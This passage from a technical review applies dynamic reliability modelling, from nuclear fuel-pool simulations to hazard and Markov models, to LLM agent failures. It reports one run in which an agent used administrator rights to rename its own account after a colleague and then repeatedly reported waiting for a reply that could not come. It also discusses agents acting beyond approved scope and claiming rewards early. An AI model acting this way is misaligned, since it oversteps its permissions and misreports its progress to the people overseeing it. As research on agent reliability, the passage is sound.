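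The 15 components form 8 minimal path sets and 69 minimal cut sets. The pool can fail only when every path set has at least one broken component. The main water source belongs to six path sets, the general power supply to four, and each generator in the first two lines to only one. An approximate committor that grows with the number of damaged path sets therefore pushes the simulation towards losing the main water source, while one based on the number of broken components gives that loss the same weight as the loss of any generator.

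Chennetier and colleagues give two reasons for leaving the water's temperature and level out of the approximations. First, the hard part is reaching a combination of failures that stops the cooling. After that, the failures only have to last long enough. Second, the formula for the jump rate compares two modes at the same temperature and level, so part of the dependence on them cancels.

The table gives the probability of failure per 100,000 missions. The last column is calculated from the standard deviations in the paper.

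| Method | Paths | Estimate | 95% confidence interval | Reduction in variance per path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 10,000,000 | 1.77 | 1.51–2.03 | – |
| Number of broken components | 10,000 | 1.79 | 1.37–2.22 | 200 times |
| Cut sets | 10,000 | 1.50 | 1.10–1.90 | 430 times |
| Path sets | 10,000 | 1.99 | 1.96–2.03 | 44,000 times |

Chennetier and colleagues suggest that the path-set version did so much better because reliable systems depend on redundancy, and this version controls how quickly one failure must follow another. With only 1,000 paths, it achieved a smaller reduction, by a factor of about 4,100. They repeated the 1,000-path simulation 50 times, and most of the intervals were still narrower than the one from ten million plain paths.

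They also lowered the probability of failure to about 4 in ten million. The path-set version estimated this probability with a standard error of 3% from 10,000 paths. Plain simulation would need about 2.4 billion paths for the same precision, so they had no practical way to check the answer.

Some of the other intervals are too narrow to trust. The cut-set interval for the pool excludes the path-set estimate. In a simpler test, on a system that fails only when all five of its components fail, plain simulation gave an interval of 6.2 to 7.2 per 100,000. Importance sampling with 1,000 paths gave 3.8 to 5.9, which doesn't overlap it. Over-biasing would produce this result, and Chennetier and colleagues note that the method's error estimates are too low in the early rounds, before it has found good parameters. Agreement between repeated runs with different starting values is probably better evidence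 than one narrow interval.

Chennetier and colleagues could list the pool's path and cut sets by hand, but finding these sets becomes impractical for very large, highly redundant systems.

### Interacting particles

Particle methods instead leave the failure rates unchanged. The program divides the mission into intervals and simulates many paths, or particles, through the first one. It then copies the paths that look closest to failure, drops the others, and continues to the next interval. Weights correct for the copying. The user supplies the score used to judge how close a path is to failure, and the best score again depends on the committor.

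*Application of the interacting particle system method to piecewise deterministic Markov processes* (Chraibi, Dutfoy and colleagues, 2019) explains that the method fails when components rarely break. Copies of a path become different only if something random happens to them. In the two-pump vessel, the chance of a failure in the first six hours is 1.2%, so about 988 of 1,000 particles would still be identical after six hours. In a system reliable enough to need a special method, all of them might be identical, and selection could not favor one over another.

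Chraibi and colleagues changed how the copies continue. For each group of identical paths, the program continues one copy without failures or repairs and weights it by the exact probability of that continuation. It forces all the other copies to depart from that continuation, drawing the time of departure from the correct conditional distribution. This last step comes from Labeau's work in the 1990s. Chraibi and colleagues proved that, for large samples, the change never increases the variance of the particle method.

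The improved method still isn't always better than plain simulation. The table compares the variances of estimates from 100,000 paths, scaled so that the variance for plain simulation is 1.

| System | Probability of failure | Original particle method | Improved particle method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Room with two heaters | 2.7 in 100,000 | 3.7 | 0.37 |
| Dam with two valves | 11 in 100,000 | 28 | 3.9 |

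The improved method was also 2.7 times slower than plain simulation for the room, which cancels the gain, and nearly 12 times slower for the dam. The scores for the dam were untuned guesses, so better ones might change the result. Still, the dam result is a reason not to rely on Chennetier and colleagues' expectation that methods that copy promising paths will lose little when the score is poor and will need less knowledge of the system than importance sampling.

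### A model with known rates

All these methods need a model that a computer can run many times. Even the most efficient simulations of the fuel pool used at least 1,000 paths. Particle methods must also be able to stop a path, copy its complete state and continue each copy separately.

The transition rates must be known as well. Every method uses them to draw the jumps, and importance sampling also uses them to calculate the weights. The confidence intervals cover only the randomness of the simulation, not errors in the rates. For the two-pump vessel, 10,000 paths with the factors of 30 and 8 give an interval of about 1.11% to 1.15%. If the pumps fail 20% more often than assumed at every temperature, the correct answer is 1.6%.

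Importance sampling makes such errors easy to explore. Chennetier and colleagues point out that an analyst can reweight the stored paths for a different set of failure rates and get a new estimate without solving the differential equations again.

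## Describing an AI agent's run as a state-dependent process

Reliability engineers start with components they can list and physical equations they already know, but anyone modelling an AI agent first has to choose the modes and variables. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a run that shows what such a model has to capture. An agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where a code repository was, then copy the code and start a server. It had administrator rights in the company chat and renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent the question to a different colleague and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. The run ended after 22 minutes with nothing copied and the account still renamed.

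An early action changed the chat system. The agent's context, the text it reads when choosing each action, then contained a false record that the question had reached Alex. Every later step started from the changed chat system and this false record.

### Modes, variables and forced jumps

The table sets the terms of the theory beside the two-pump vessel and a possible description of an agent's run.

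| Theory | Two-pump vessel | Agent's run |
|---|---|---|
| Mode | Both pumps working, one failed, both failed | On course, working from an error, recovered, failed |
| Process variables | Temperature | Length of the context, number of uncorrected errors, changes to files and accounts |
| Random jump | A pump fails | An error enters, or the agent corrects one |
| Forced jump | The safety switch acts at 60 °C | Software summarises a full context, or the budget runs out |
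| Top event | The liquid reaches 100 °C | The task fails, or the agent causes lasting harm |
| Clock | Hours | Steps, tokens or minutes |

The modes depend on separating errors from failures. *Failure as a Process* (2026), a study of coding agents, uses "error" for a problem at one step and "failure" for the final outcome of the run. It calls an error unrecoverable if the researchers never saw the agent recover from it, which doesn't prove that recovery was impossible.

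Modes are hard to identify even in hindsight. Wang and colleagues had a language model read 95 failed runs and mark the step where the decisive fault entered. For 88 of these runs, people had already marked the mistake whose correction would have saved the run. The two marks fell on the same step in 40 of those 88. Some disagreement is natural because the marks answer slightly different questions, but two sensors measuring the same physical variable would agree far more often.

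Changes to files and accounts belong in the state because they outlast the context. *SWE-Residual* (2026) tests coding agents by starting them from what earlier failed attempts left behind. Its 198 starting states include edited files, installed software and running virtual machines. Many are nearly correct. On one of the two source benchmarks, the median state passes 98.4% of the tests. An agent that begins there with an empty context still inherits the earlier changes. Similarly, restoring the chat agent's memory would not have renamed the account. Wang and colleagues judge that restoring the agent's own state to just before the fault would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In most of the others, the fault lay in the plan, the task description or a stopping rule, and the restored agent would have repeated it.

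Summarising the context is a jump that changes the process variables themselves. The context immediately gets shorter and loses some information. Piecewise-deterministic Markov processes allow such jumps.

A run that reaches its budget before the top event happens is censored in the statistical sense, meaning that nobody knows whether the event would have happened later. The same is true of a vessel still below 100 °C when the mission ends. Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, audited 102 agent-safety evaluations and found that 79 grouped out-of-budget runs with failures. This inflates the estimated hazard, most of all where the budget is tight.

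### Steps, tokens or minutes

Agent data usually come as probabilities per step, while the equations of the earlier sections use rates. If a step lasts a time $\Delta$ and the rate $\lambda$ stays constant during it, the probability $p$ of the event within the step is

$$p=1-e^{-\lambda\Delta},\qquad \lambda=-\frac{\ln(1-p)}{\Delta}.$$

A 5% chance per step corresponds to a rate of 0.0513 per step, or 0.103 per minute if each step takes 30 seconds. The probability and the rate per step are close when the probability is small and diverge as it grows. A 50% chance per step corresponds to a rate of 0.69 per step.

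When two events compete, the analyst should convert their total and then divide it in proportion. Suppose an agent working from an error recovers with probability 0.5 per step and fails with probability 0.05. The total of 0.55 gives a rate of 0.80 per step, of which one-eleventh, 0.073, belongs to failure. Converting the 0.05 separately would give 0.051, which is too low because it ignores the runs that recovered before they could fail. (This assumes that no run changes mode twice within a step.)

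Whether a failure rate looks constant also depends on how time is measured. If steps take longer as the context grows, a constant hazard per step becomes a falling hazard per minute. The run with the renamed account had 98 agent actions in 22 minutes, but only two of them changed anything outside the agent, and those two did the damage. Wang and colleagues point out that errors lengthen runs, since repeated failures can turn a task of 20 operations into one of 80. Long runs may therefore fail more often partly because errors made them longer. A reactor's mission time doesn't have this problem, because a failed pump doesn't lengthen it.

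### Constant rates that produce a rising hazard

Wang and colleagues illustrate the importance of recovery with a three-state model in which a run is clean, contaminated or failed. At each step, an error contaminates a clean run with probability $q$. A contaminated run recovers with probability $r$, fails permanently with probability $b$, and otherwise stays contaminated.

Let $c_t$ and $x_t$ be the probabilities that the run is clean or contaminated after $t$ steps. Starting from $c_0=1$ and $x_0=0$,

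$$c_{t+1}=(1-q)\,c_t+r\,x_t,\qquad x_{t+1}=q\,c_t+(1-r-b)\,x_t.$$

Only contaminated runs can fail, so the hazard at the next step, averaged over the runs that have not yet failed, is

$$h_{t+1}=\frac{b\,x_t}{c_t+x_t}.$$

The paper's illustrative values are $q=0.03$ and $b=0.05$. The hazard is zero at the first step because the run starts clean. At the second step it is $0.05\times0.03$, or 0.15%. It then rises until the contaminated share of the surviving runs stops changing.

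| Step | Hazard, $r=0$ | Hazard, $r=0.25$ | Hazard, $r=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.15% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| 5 | 0.54% | 0.36% | 0.25% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.45% | 0.26% |
| 50 | 2.4% | 0.46% | 0.26% |
| 100 | 2.8% | 0.46% | 0.26% |
| **Survival to step 100** | **11%** | **64%** | **77%** |

Without recovery, survival to step $N$ is $2.5\times0.97^N-1.5\times0.95^N$, which is 0.110 at step 100. The paper's equation gives the same values, and its text rounds the first two survival figures to 0.1 and 0.6. If $q$, $b$ and $r$ are treated as rates per step in continuous time, survival is 0.114 for $r=0$ and 0.775 for $r=0.5$, so the step size hardly matters here.

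The hazard in this model rises because failure requires two events in sequence, and the first takes time to happen. Nothing in the model depends on the length of the context or the number of steps, but an analyst who saw only the failure times in the first column might attribute the rise to the context filling up. A rising hazard in run data is therefore weak evidence for the kind of feedback that heat produces in the vessel.

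Wang and colleagues conclude that long-run survival in the model depends mainly on $r$, which is true when $q$ and $b$ are fixed, as in their comparison. But preventing errors helps about as much as improving recovery. Starting from $r=0.25$, doubling the recovery probability raises survival at step 100 from 64% to 77%, and halving $q$ instead raises it to 79%.

The model also returns a recovered run to the clean state, so a past error has no effect on later steps. If the old error, still visible in the context, instead doubled the chance of a new one to 6% per step, survival at step 100 would fall from 64% to 51% with $r=0.25$. The recovered mode is worth keeping separate if such an effect exists, and the experiments in the next section address whether it does.

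Since the model has no way to finish a task, every run in it eventually fails. Let a clean run complete its task with probability $s$ per step. The chances of eventual failure from the clean and contaminated states, $u_c$ and $u_x$, then satisfy

$$u_c=\frac{q\,u_x}{q+s},\qquad u_x=\frac{b+r\,u_c}{b+r}.$$

These are the committors of the two states for a mission with no time limit. With $s=0.02$, a run that starts clean fails 60% of the time when $r=0$, 20% when $r=0.25$ and 12% when $r=0.5$.

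Bouke's model handles several endings in a more general way. Each attempt ends in approved completion, a safe stop or an action beyond the agent's approved scope, or else the run continues. If an out-of-scope effect has probability $e$ at each attempt and all endings together have probability $h$, the chance of such an effect within $n$ attempts is

$$\frac{e}{h}\left[1-(1-h)^n\right].$$

If each attempt has a 1% chance of completing the task and a 1% chance of causing an out-of-scope effect, the chance of an out-of-scope effect within ten attempts is 9.2%. If both chances are 10% per attempt, it is 44.6%, even though both agents would eventually overstep in half of their runs. An overstepping rate measured at one budget therefore cannot be applied to another without knowing how fast runs end.

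Bouke also writes $e$ as the probability that the agent attempts something out of scope, times the probability that the environment lets the attempt succeed. Better training mainly lowers the first factor, and tighter permissions mainly lower the second. The two factors are not fully independent, because blocked attempts can change what the agent tries next.

### Whether the present state is enough

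If a language model's weights and sampling settings are fixed, its next token (a word or part of a word) depends only on its context. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat et al., 2024) proves that such a model is exactly a finite Markov chain whose states are all the texts that fit in its context window. Once the window is full, the chain drops the oldest token each time it adds a new one.

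An agent's state must include its environment as well as its context, because tool results come from the environment and a saved file can restore text that has dropped out of the context. Together, the context and environment are close to a Markov state.

The description is far too large to use. Zekri and colleagues computed the whole transition matrix for a toy model with two symbols and a window of three, which has 14 states. But for GPT-3, a language model from 2020, they estimated about $10^{9632}$ possible transitions. Complete histories have the same problem, as described in "Delays, memory and digital components", so the analyst needs a short summary, such as the mode, the length of the context and the number of uncorrected errors.

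A summary of the run so far is sufficient if it has the Markov property, meaning that once the summary is known, the earlier history doesn't help predict how the run will continue. *ATLAS* (2026) looks for such summaries by learning hidden states from differences in how runs continue, instead of assuming that the observed labels are enough.

Tran-Truong and Le (2026), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, test a given set of states in two ways. First, they compare a chain in which the next state depends only on the current one with a chain in which it also depends on the state before. They choose between the two using the Akaike information criterion, which weighs fit against the number of parameters. With five states and two possible endings, the first chain has about 30 free parameters and the second about 150, so the second is chosen only if it raises the log-likelihood by more than 120. Second,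 they compare the times the fitted chain takes to reach success with the times in the recorded runs.

On 15 artificial data sets in which the previous state did matter, the comparison of success times never rejected the Markov chain, while the Akaike criterion rejected it on all 15. A Markov chain can evidently reproduce the success times of runs while getting their paths to success wrong.

Looking back one extra step may still be too little. In the 88 runs mentioned above, the median distance from the fault to its visible symptom was 5.5 steps, and the longest was 126. A stricter test would check whether adding features of the whole run, such as the time since the last error, improves predictions on held-out runs. A Markov model can represent dependence on the previous step alone. For example, *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) estimates that a step off the usual route raises the chance that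 the next step is also off it by 22.7 percentage points, and a Markov model can include this effect by making "off the route" part of the state.

With software, unlike with a reactor, the analyst can also take two saved runs with the same summary but different histories, continue each one many times, and compare how often they fail. If the failure rates differ, the summary leaves out something that affects failure. Detecting a difference between failure rates of 20% and 30% takes about 290 continuations of each run. This works only if the environment can be copied too, which rules out runs that have sent real messages or payments.

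A state's error rate can be higher in failed runs than in successful ones even in a perfectly Markov system, because sorting runs by their ending selects those in which more went wrong. Comparing the two groups therefore does not test the Markov property. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) derives a machine with 10 states from 500 runs of a coding agent. In the file-editing state, the error rate was 0.31 in the failed runs and 0.12 in the successful ones. This difference does not by itself show that "editing" hides two different conditions. In the three-state model with completion and $r=0.25$, every clean run has a 3% chance of an error at each step, yet the rate is $q\,u_x/u_c$, or 5%, among runs that eventually fail and 2.5% among those that succeed. The same formula gave the best jump rates for simulating rare failures.

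### Assumptions that hold for a tank and fail for an agent

In the heated tank, differential equations determine the level and temperature between jumps. No such equation governs an agent's slow variables. The context grows by a few words after one tool call and by thousands after the next, and the number of uncorrected errors changes only when an error is made or corrected. The analyst can still formally treat every change as a jump at the end of a step, as Brissaud and colleagues do for digital transmitters, but can't use physics to fill in missing data. With the heat equation, an analyst can predict how fast a tank will warm in a combination of failures that nobody has seen, but for an agent, someone has to measure how the variables change in every mode.

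The transition rates also change between runs. A provider may replace the model, or the operator may add a tool, and either change can alter every rate at once. Noorain, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents*, found that the hosting service had retired the generation of models they had planned to use before they could run the study. Adding the model's version to the state keeps the description correct, but the analyst then has no failure data for a new version, whereas pump failure rates stay useful for decades.

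Bouke notes that an agent that knows its budget may behave differently as it nears the end of it, a further dependence with no counterpart in a tank. The estimated hazards remain valid for that budget but may not apply to a longer one.

Finally, other agents and users act on the same environment. Vaddi and colleagues faced a similar problem with attackers and reactor operators, and included the latest actions of both in the state. That is feasible for one operator with a short list of actions, but much harder for a shared code repository. Bouke warns against assuming that agents running at the same time fail independently. Agents built on the same model and given the same task may all make the same mistake. If each of 20 agents has a 1% chance of acting out of scope, the chance that at least one does is 18% if they fail independently, but can be anywhere from 1% to 20% without that assumption.

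### Markov models and the data behind them

The three-state model's parameters are not based on any data. Wang and colleagues' annotated runs can't be used to estimate them, because the sample contains only failed runs and so leaves out every run that recovered and succeeded. For the same reason, the sample doesn't establish that $r$ is close to zero, even though something flagged a deviation in 31% of the runs and no response fully removed the deviated state.

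Tran-Truong and Le's pipeline is meant for real runs. It groups steps into states such as planning, calling a tool and retrying, estimates the transition probabilities, and applies the two tests described above. To validate it, they generated 400 runs for each of seven artificial frameworks, fitted a chain to half of the runs and predicted the other half. The predicted probability of success within a given number of steps was off by at most 0.053. All the runs came from Markov chains, so, as Tran-Truong and Le say, this shows that the method can recover such a chain but does not prove that real agents behave like one.

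Noorain and colleagues used real data but could not estimate the recovery rate. They gave language models chains of up to eight tool calls, where each tool transforms a number using constants that the language model never sees. They model a run as having one clean state and two poisoned states, one for errors of syntax and one for errors of meaning. They scored each call by exact match with the one correct chain. After a single wrong call, the language model has a wrong number and cannot work out the right one, so every later call counts as wrong even if the language model follows the rules perfectly. None of the 869 calls made after an error counted as correct, and the data would have been the same if the language models had corrected themselves 20% of the time.

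The scoring rule also fixed the other main parameter, severity, at exactly 1. Severity is the share of accuracy lost after an error. A statistical fit instead estimated it at 0.92 for one AI model and 0.73 for the other, and the standard diagnostics showed no problem. The researchers then rescored the same answers, giving credit for calls that correctly continued from the number the AI model actually held. Severity fell to 0.15 for one model and 0.32 for the other, though both models are small and the intervals are wide. Recovery, the $r$ of the three-state model, remained unobservable. Any study that scores steps against a fixed answer key will have the same problem if the AI model cannot reconstruct the key after a mistake.

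Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Memory-Dependent Reliability of LLMs*, model the chance of a correct answer as depending on the type of question and on a hidden state of the session that changes from one question to the next. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 long series of benchmark questions, leaving all earlier questions and answers in the context. They fitted versions of the model with different numbers of hidden states to the first 70% of each session and chose between them by how well they predicted the rest. They settled on three states for Claude on reasoning and GPT-5.2 on coding, where several states predicted better than one.

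This is a good test of whether outcomes are independent, because they would be if there were only one hidden state. It doesn't show that the growing context causes the dependence, because benchmarks often put similar questions next to each other, and a run of hard questions also produces a cluster of failures. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues therefore also report results for other orderings. Their model keeps transition probabilities constant throughout a session, and they acknowledge that context drift or a dependence on past failures would require probabilities that change. The model therefore leaves out the dependence that defines dynamic reliability.

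Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, models whole attempts. The first attempt at a task succeeds with probability $p_0$. A failed attempt stays in the context, and every later attempt succeeds with a lower probability $p_1$. The chance of success within $n$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p_0)(1-p_1)^{n-1}.$$

One company's coding agent solved 76.1% of issues at the first attempt and 81.2% within three. If the attempts had been independent, it would have solved 98.6% within three. Yang solves the equation for $p_1$, gets 0.113, and reports that the model fits with an error below 0.001. Because the equation has one unknown and only one number to match, the fit had to be nearly exact, so it is no evidence for the model.

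Differences between tasks explain the figures equally well. If about 81% of the issues are solvable, each with a 94% chance at every attempt, and the rest are impossible, the results are again 76.1% and 81.2%, without any effect of context. Yang's own comparison with two other agents, which started each attempt afresh, supports this explanation. They solved 49.5% and 44.1% in five attempts, even further below the 86.7% and 79.0% predicted for independent attempts. Yang attributes those gaps to task difficulty, and the data do not rule out the same cause for the first agent.

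### Health measures as covariates

A less demanding approach leaves out the chain of states and estimates only how the hazard depends on measurable conditions, which statisticians call covariates. The standard tool is the Cox model. For a single covariate $x(t)$ that changes during the run,

$$h(t)=h_0(t)\,e^{\beta x(t)},$$

where $h_0(t)$ is a baseline hazard and $\beta$ is the strength of the effect. The pump in warming liquid has exactly this form, with a baseline of 0.001 per hour, $\beta=0.05$ and $x$ equal to the number of degrees above 20 °C.

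Researchers have fitted several such models to language-model data. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) uses a version for discrete steps, a logistic regression with a separate term for each step. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) and *Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025) use the Cox model. *ADE-PRF* (Liu, 2026) proposes using the Cox model to monitor multi-agent systems in daily use.

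| Work | Event | What the hazard depends on | Fitted to data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* | Agent claims a reward too early | Step, experimental condition, model family | Yes, runs of up to 20 steps |
| *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* | Agent first reaches the correct answer | Kinds of leaked test material found so far | Yes, search runs |
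| *Time-To-Inconsistency* | Model's answers become inconsistent | Drift in the conversation, length, repetition | Yes, conversations with many turns |
| Liu | System stops working reliably | Consistency, completeness of reasoning, response delay | Survival curves are a hypothesis |

The search study comes closest in form to a state-dependent hazard, because its covariates change during the run. But its event is a success, so a higher hazard means the agent finds the answer sooner. In the study of early claims, the covariates are mainly conditions that the experimenters set, so they show which set-ups are riskier but little about how a particular run deteriorates.

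The Cox model assumes that a covariate multiplies the hazard by the same factor at every point in the conversation. *Time-To-Inconsistency* tests this assumption, which the others could easily violate. Drift from one prompt to the next failed the test, while cumulative drift and length passed. The paper therefore treats its Cox results mainly as descriptions of average effects and relies on other survival models for its main conclusions.

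Liu's proposal is the closest to industrial condition monitoring. Liu combines 20 signals into a health score and suggests using health measures to predict the remaining reliable operating time. Over 15 days, the monitoring produced 154,906 valid samples from six agent set-ups but only two episodes of degradation. Two episodes are too few to estimate the effects of several covariates, however many healthy samples there are. Liu's reported accuracy is for predicting the health score eight hours ahead, not failures.

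Even a well-fitted Cox model describes only half of the loop, because it gives the hazard only once the covariates are known, as the pump's formula gives a failure rate once the temperature is known. To predict whether a new run will survive another 50 steps, the analyst also needs to know how the covariates will change over those steps, including in response to the agent's own errors. In the vessel, an equation for the temperature describes this change. None of these four works jointly models the changes in an agent's covariates and its risk of failure.

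## Experiments on whether accumulated context raises the chance of failure

Long runs contain more text and more past errors than short ones, but they also tend to involve harder tasks, so a higher failure rate in long runs would not by itself show that the text or the errors cause failure. To find out what raises the hazard, a researcher has to change one thing about a run and keep the task the same.

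The main possible causes are the length of the context, the agent's own errors within it, and the state of the files, accounts and web pages that the agent works on. The remedy depends on the cause. Shortening the context should help if length is the cause, and removing the errors should help at any length if they are the cause, but neither will repair a damaged file.

### Planted errors

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, designed a task in which every step is easy and no planning is needed. The prompt contains a dictionary that maps five-letter words to numbers between −99 and 99. At each turn the model receives one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. The team tested seven open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, on 100 samples.

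All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made errors in more than half of its runs within 15 turns. At a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, half of the runs would still be free of errors after about 69 turns.

A turn counts as correct if the total changes by the right amount, even when the previous total was wrong. This avoids the scoring problem that made it impossible to observe recovery in the tool-call study by Noorain and colleagues. Accuracy per turn still declined as the runs went on.

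To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones with a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Even after an error-free history, the seven models were less accurate than at turn 1, which suggests that length itself lowers accuracy. Harder sums may explain a little of this drop, since the totals are larger by turn 100, typically with three digits. Accuracy at turn 100 fell further as the share of planted errors rose. Neither length nor difficulty can explain this further drop, because the comparisons hold the turn and the task fixed.

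Larger models stayed accurate over long histories unless those histories contained errors. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history, but became less accurate as errors were added. Sinha and colleagues call this drop in accuracy self-conditioning. They suggest that the model continues the pattern in its context, including a pattern of mistakes.

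Thinking models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to write out their reasoning before answering, do not show the effect. With thinking enabled, the Qwen3 models were equally accurate at turn 100 whatever the error rate in their history, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their reasoning did not refer to those answers, so they presumably recalculated the total from the words, which all remain in the context. An agent that has overwritten a file may be unable to start again in this way because the original contents may be lost.

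For models without thinking, an instruction to check the previous total did not solve the problem. It helped the Gemma models at first, but the extra text then filled their context sooner. Deleting older turns worked better, but it suits only tasks that don't need those turns.

Sinha and colleagues also read published annotations of failed agent runs. They estimate that about 20% of failures on GAIA (general research questions), 48% on ALFWorld (simulated household tasks) and 33% on WebShop (simulated shopping) resemble self-conditioning. They looked for agents that repeated earlier mistakes, but an agent that cannot do the task will also repeat its mistakes, so task difficulty could explain many of these cases.

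Error rates measured on one generation of models are a poor guide to error rates in the next. When asked to add many numbers within a single reply, DeepSeek-V3 without thinking failed when given more than six, while GPT-5 could add 2,176 with at least 80% accuracy.

### A ledger with three kinds of error

*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) tests separately the skills that a long run requires. The model keeps a ledger for 400 steps. At each step it receives a record, adds two integers, copies a code, increases a counter by one, and reports whether the code has appeared before. Its own answers, right or wrong, stay in the context. The main tests used Qwen3-8B with thinking turned off, in 20 runs on each of two machines. The table gives the hazard per step for each kind of error on one machine, counting only steps before the first error of that kind.

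| Skill | Up to step 200 | After step 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising a repeated code | 0.19% | 1.1% |
| Keeping the counter | 0 | 0 |
| Adding and copying | 0.4–0.5% | 0.4–0.5% |

The sixfold rise in the first row is partly due to the task getting harder late in the run. A code can reappear after a gap of 150 or 300 steps only late in the run, and the model missed 28 of 160 such repeats. It missed far fewer codes that reappeared after 5 or 40 steps, and it missed no more of these late in the run than early.

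The rest of the rise comes from new codes that the model wrongly reported as repeats. It made this error on 1 of 3,860 new codes before step 200 and on 39 of 3,740 afterwards. Either the length of the context or the number of stored codes could be responsible. *Unable to Forget* (2025) supports the second explanation, because it found that models became steadily worse at recalling the latest value of an item as overwritten values accumulated.

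The hazard seems to rise even when the model has made no earlier errors. When Serval counted only steps with an error-free history, the hazard still rose from 0.1% to 1.3%, though this result is based on five late errors. After step 173, the hazard was much lower for larger models, at 0.16% per step for the 14-billion-parameter model and 0.05% for the 32-billion one, compared with 1.3% for the 8-billion one.

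Next, Serval inserted a block of irrelevant text before each record. The counter, which had not failed in 16,000 steps across the two machines, now failed in all 20 runs on each machine. Prompt length does not explain this well, because the prompt included only the current record's block and was just 14% longer than usual at step 100. By step 400, the undisturbed runs had contexts several times that length and still no counter errors.

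With a shorter block listing the codes seen so far, half of the runs had a counter error by about step 18, compared with step 114 for the irrelevant text. Serval expected the relevance of the codes to matter, but a follow-up with codes from outside the ledger was inconclusive. The counter failed in 19 of 20 runs with each list. Adding and copying showed no clear change with any of these blocks.

Another test changed the counter in the model's own history once, by 10. All 20 runs kept counting from the wrong value. When a correct reminder preceded every later record, all 20 returned to the right value within two steps. In the previous section's three-state model, the chance of recovery was therefore close to zero without outside information and close to one with it.

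The reminder also protected the counter against the irrelevant text. Over 200 steps, the counter failed in 15 of 20 runs with the irrelevant text alone, in 19 when a neutral text as long as the reminder was added, and in none when the reminder was added instead. A single reminder after the first error was less reliable. The counter returned to the right count for at least five steps in 8 of 15 runs, but went wrong again in 4 of those 8.

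Adding one is equally easy at every step, so differences in difficulty cannot explain the counter results. These results may not carry over to thinking models, which Serval did not test. The reminder also came from software that already had the right number, and an agent doing real work would need a similar source of correct values.

### Longer answers and the accuracy cliff

Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested stronger models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, in *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, but scored each answer only as a whole. The tasks were shifting every letter of a string along the alphabet, adding two long integers, and multiplying strings of quantum operators. The models had no tools and were usually given 100 problems at each length.

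If each position had the same independent chance of an error, the probability of a fully correct answer would fall exponentially with the length $N$. Hou and colleagues fitted a more general formula,

$$P(N)=\exp\left(-\beta_0\,N\,\alpha^{N-1}\right),$$

where $\beta_0$ is the error rate for a single step and $\alpha$ describes how the rate grows with length. A constant rate means $\alpha=1$. The data rejected this on all 19 combinations of model and task, and the fitted values of $\alpha$ ranged from 1.003 to 1.10. Small departures from 1 matter a great deal, as the following example with $\beta_0=0.001$ shows.

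| Length | Correct answers, $\alpha=1$ | Correct answers, $\alpha=1.01$ |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 95% | 92% |
| 100 | 90% | 77% |
| 200 | 82% | 23% |

Three other formulas with two parameters fitted about as well, so the data establish the steep fall but not its exact shape.

These results also do not show that the risk rises over the course of an answer. In the formula, the error rate depends on the total length, so a long string could be riskier from its first letter. A longer string is also a bigger problem and can require carrying digits over a longer distance. Difficulty can therefore explain part of the result, but only if it grows with length. If the only effect were that problems of the same length differed in difficulty, accuracy would fall more slowly than exponentially, because the longest correct answers would come mostly from the easy problems.

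Another test split the same total work into parts with separate prompts. If the error rate were constant, splitting would make no difference. For Gemini 2.5 Pro on the operator task, the length at which half of the answers were correct rose from about 80 to 136 with two parts and 155 with three. For the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash, mistakes in splitting and recombining the problem cancelled much of the gain. These lengths are far below the models' context limits, so a full context cannot explain the collapse in accuracy.

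### Web agents with a longer history

Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Long-Context Reasoning in LLM-Based WebAgents*, tested agents on live websites with histories of different lengths. They took 56 tasks that Claude models had already completed and split each into two parts, with the second depending on the first. For example, an agent might find hotels near an airport and later have to find restaurants near "that airport". Between the parts, they inserted records of unrelated tasks until the context reached a chosen length, up to 150,000 tokens.

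GPT-4.1 completed 44.4% of the tasks with nothing inserted and 2.7% at 150,000 tokens. For o4-mini, a reasoning model, the success rate fell from 46.2% to 21.2%.

Both conditions use the same tasks, so ordinary difficulty is fixed, but the experiment changes the environment along with the context. After the insertion, the agent starts on the website of the last unrelated task and has to remember where the original task took place. Averaged over the context lengths, GPT-4.1 failed to return to the right website in 72% of attempts, and o4-mini in 41%. Of the attempts that did return, GPT-4.1 completed 25% and o4-mini 37%, which is much closer to their success rates without inserted history. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a review of 27 papers, attributes the decline to loops and forgotten objectives rather than failed retrieval, but judging by these figures,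 the two explanations seem hard to separate. An agent that forgets which website it needs will often loop on the wrong one. A run with the same long history and the correct starting page would show how much of the loss comes from the context alone.

Cutting the context can also make agents perform worse. *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) reports that on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated apps, the pass rate fell as the context budget shrank, and fell more sharply on longer tasks, although the agents could look up the lost information again. *T1* (2026) describes a training campaign in which 98.3% of attempts to write a full summary of the context failed, leaving the agents with a short fragment of their history. They repeated finished work, and the average run grew from 22 to 30 turns. If the hazard simply rose with context length, performance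 should have improved in both cases.

### Coding agents after a failed action

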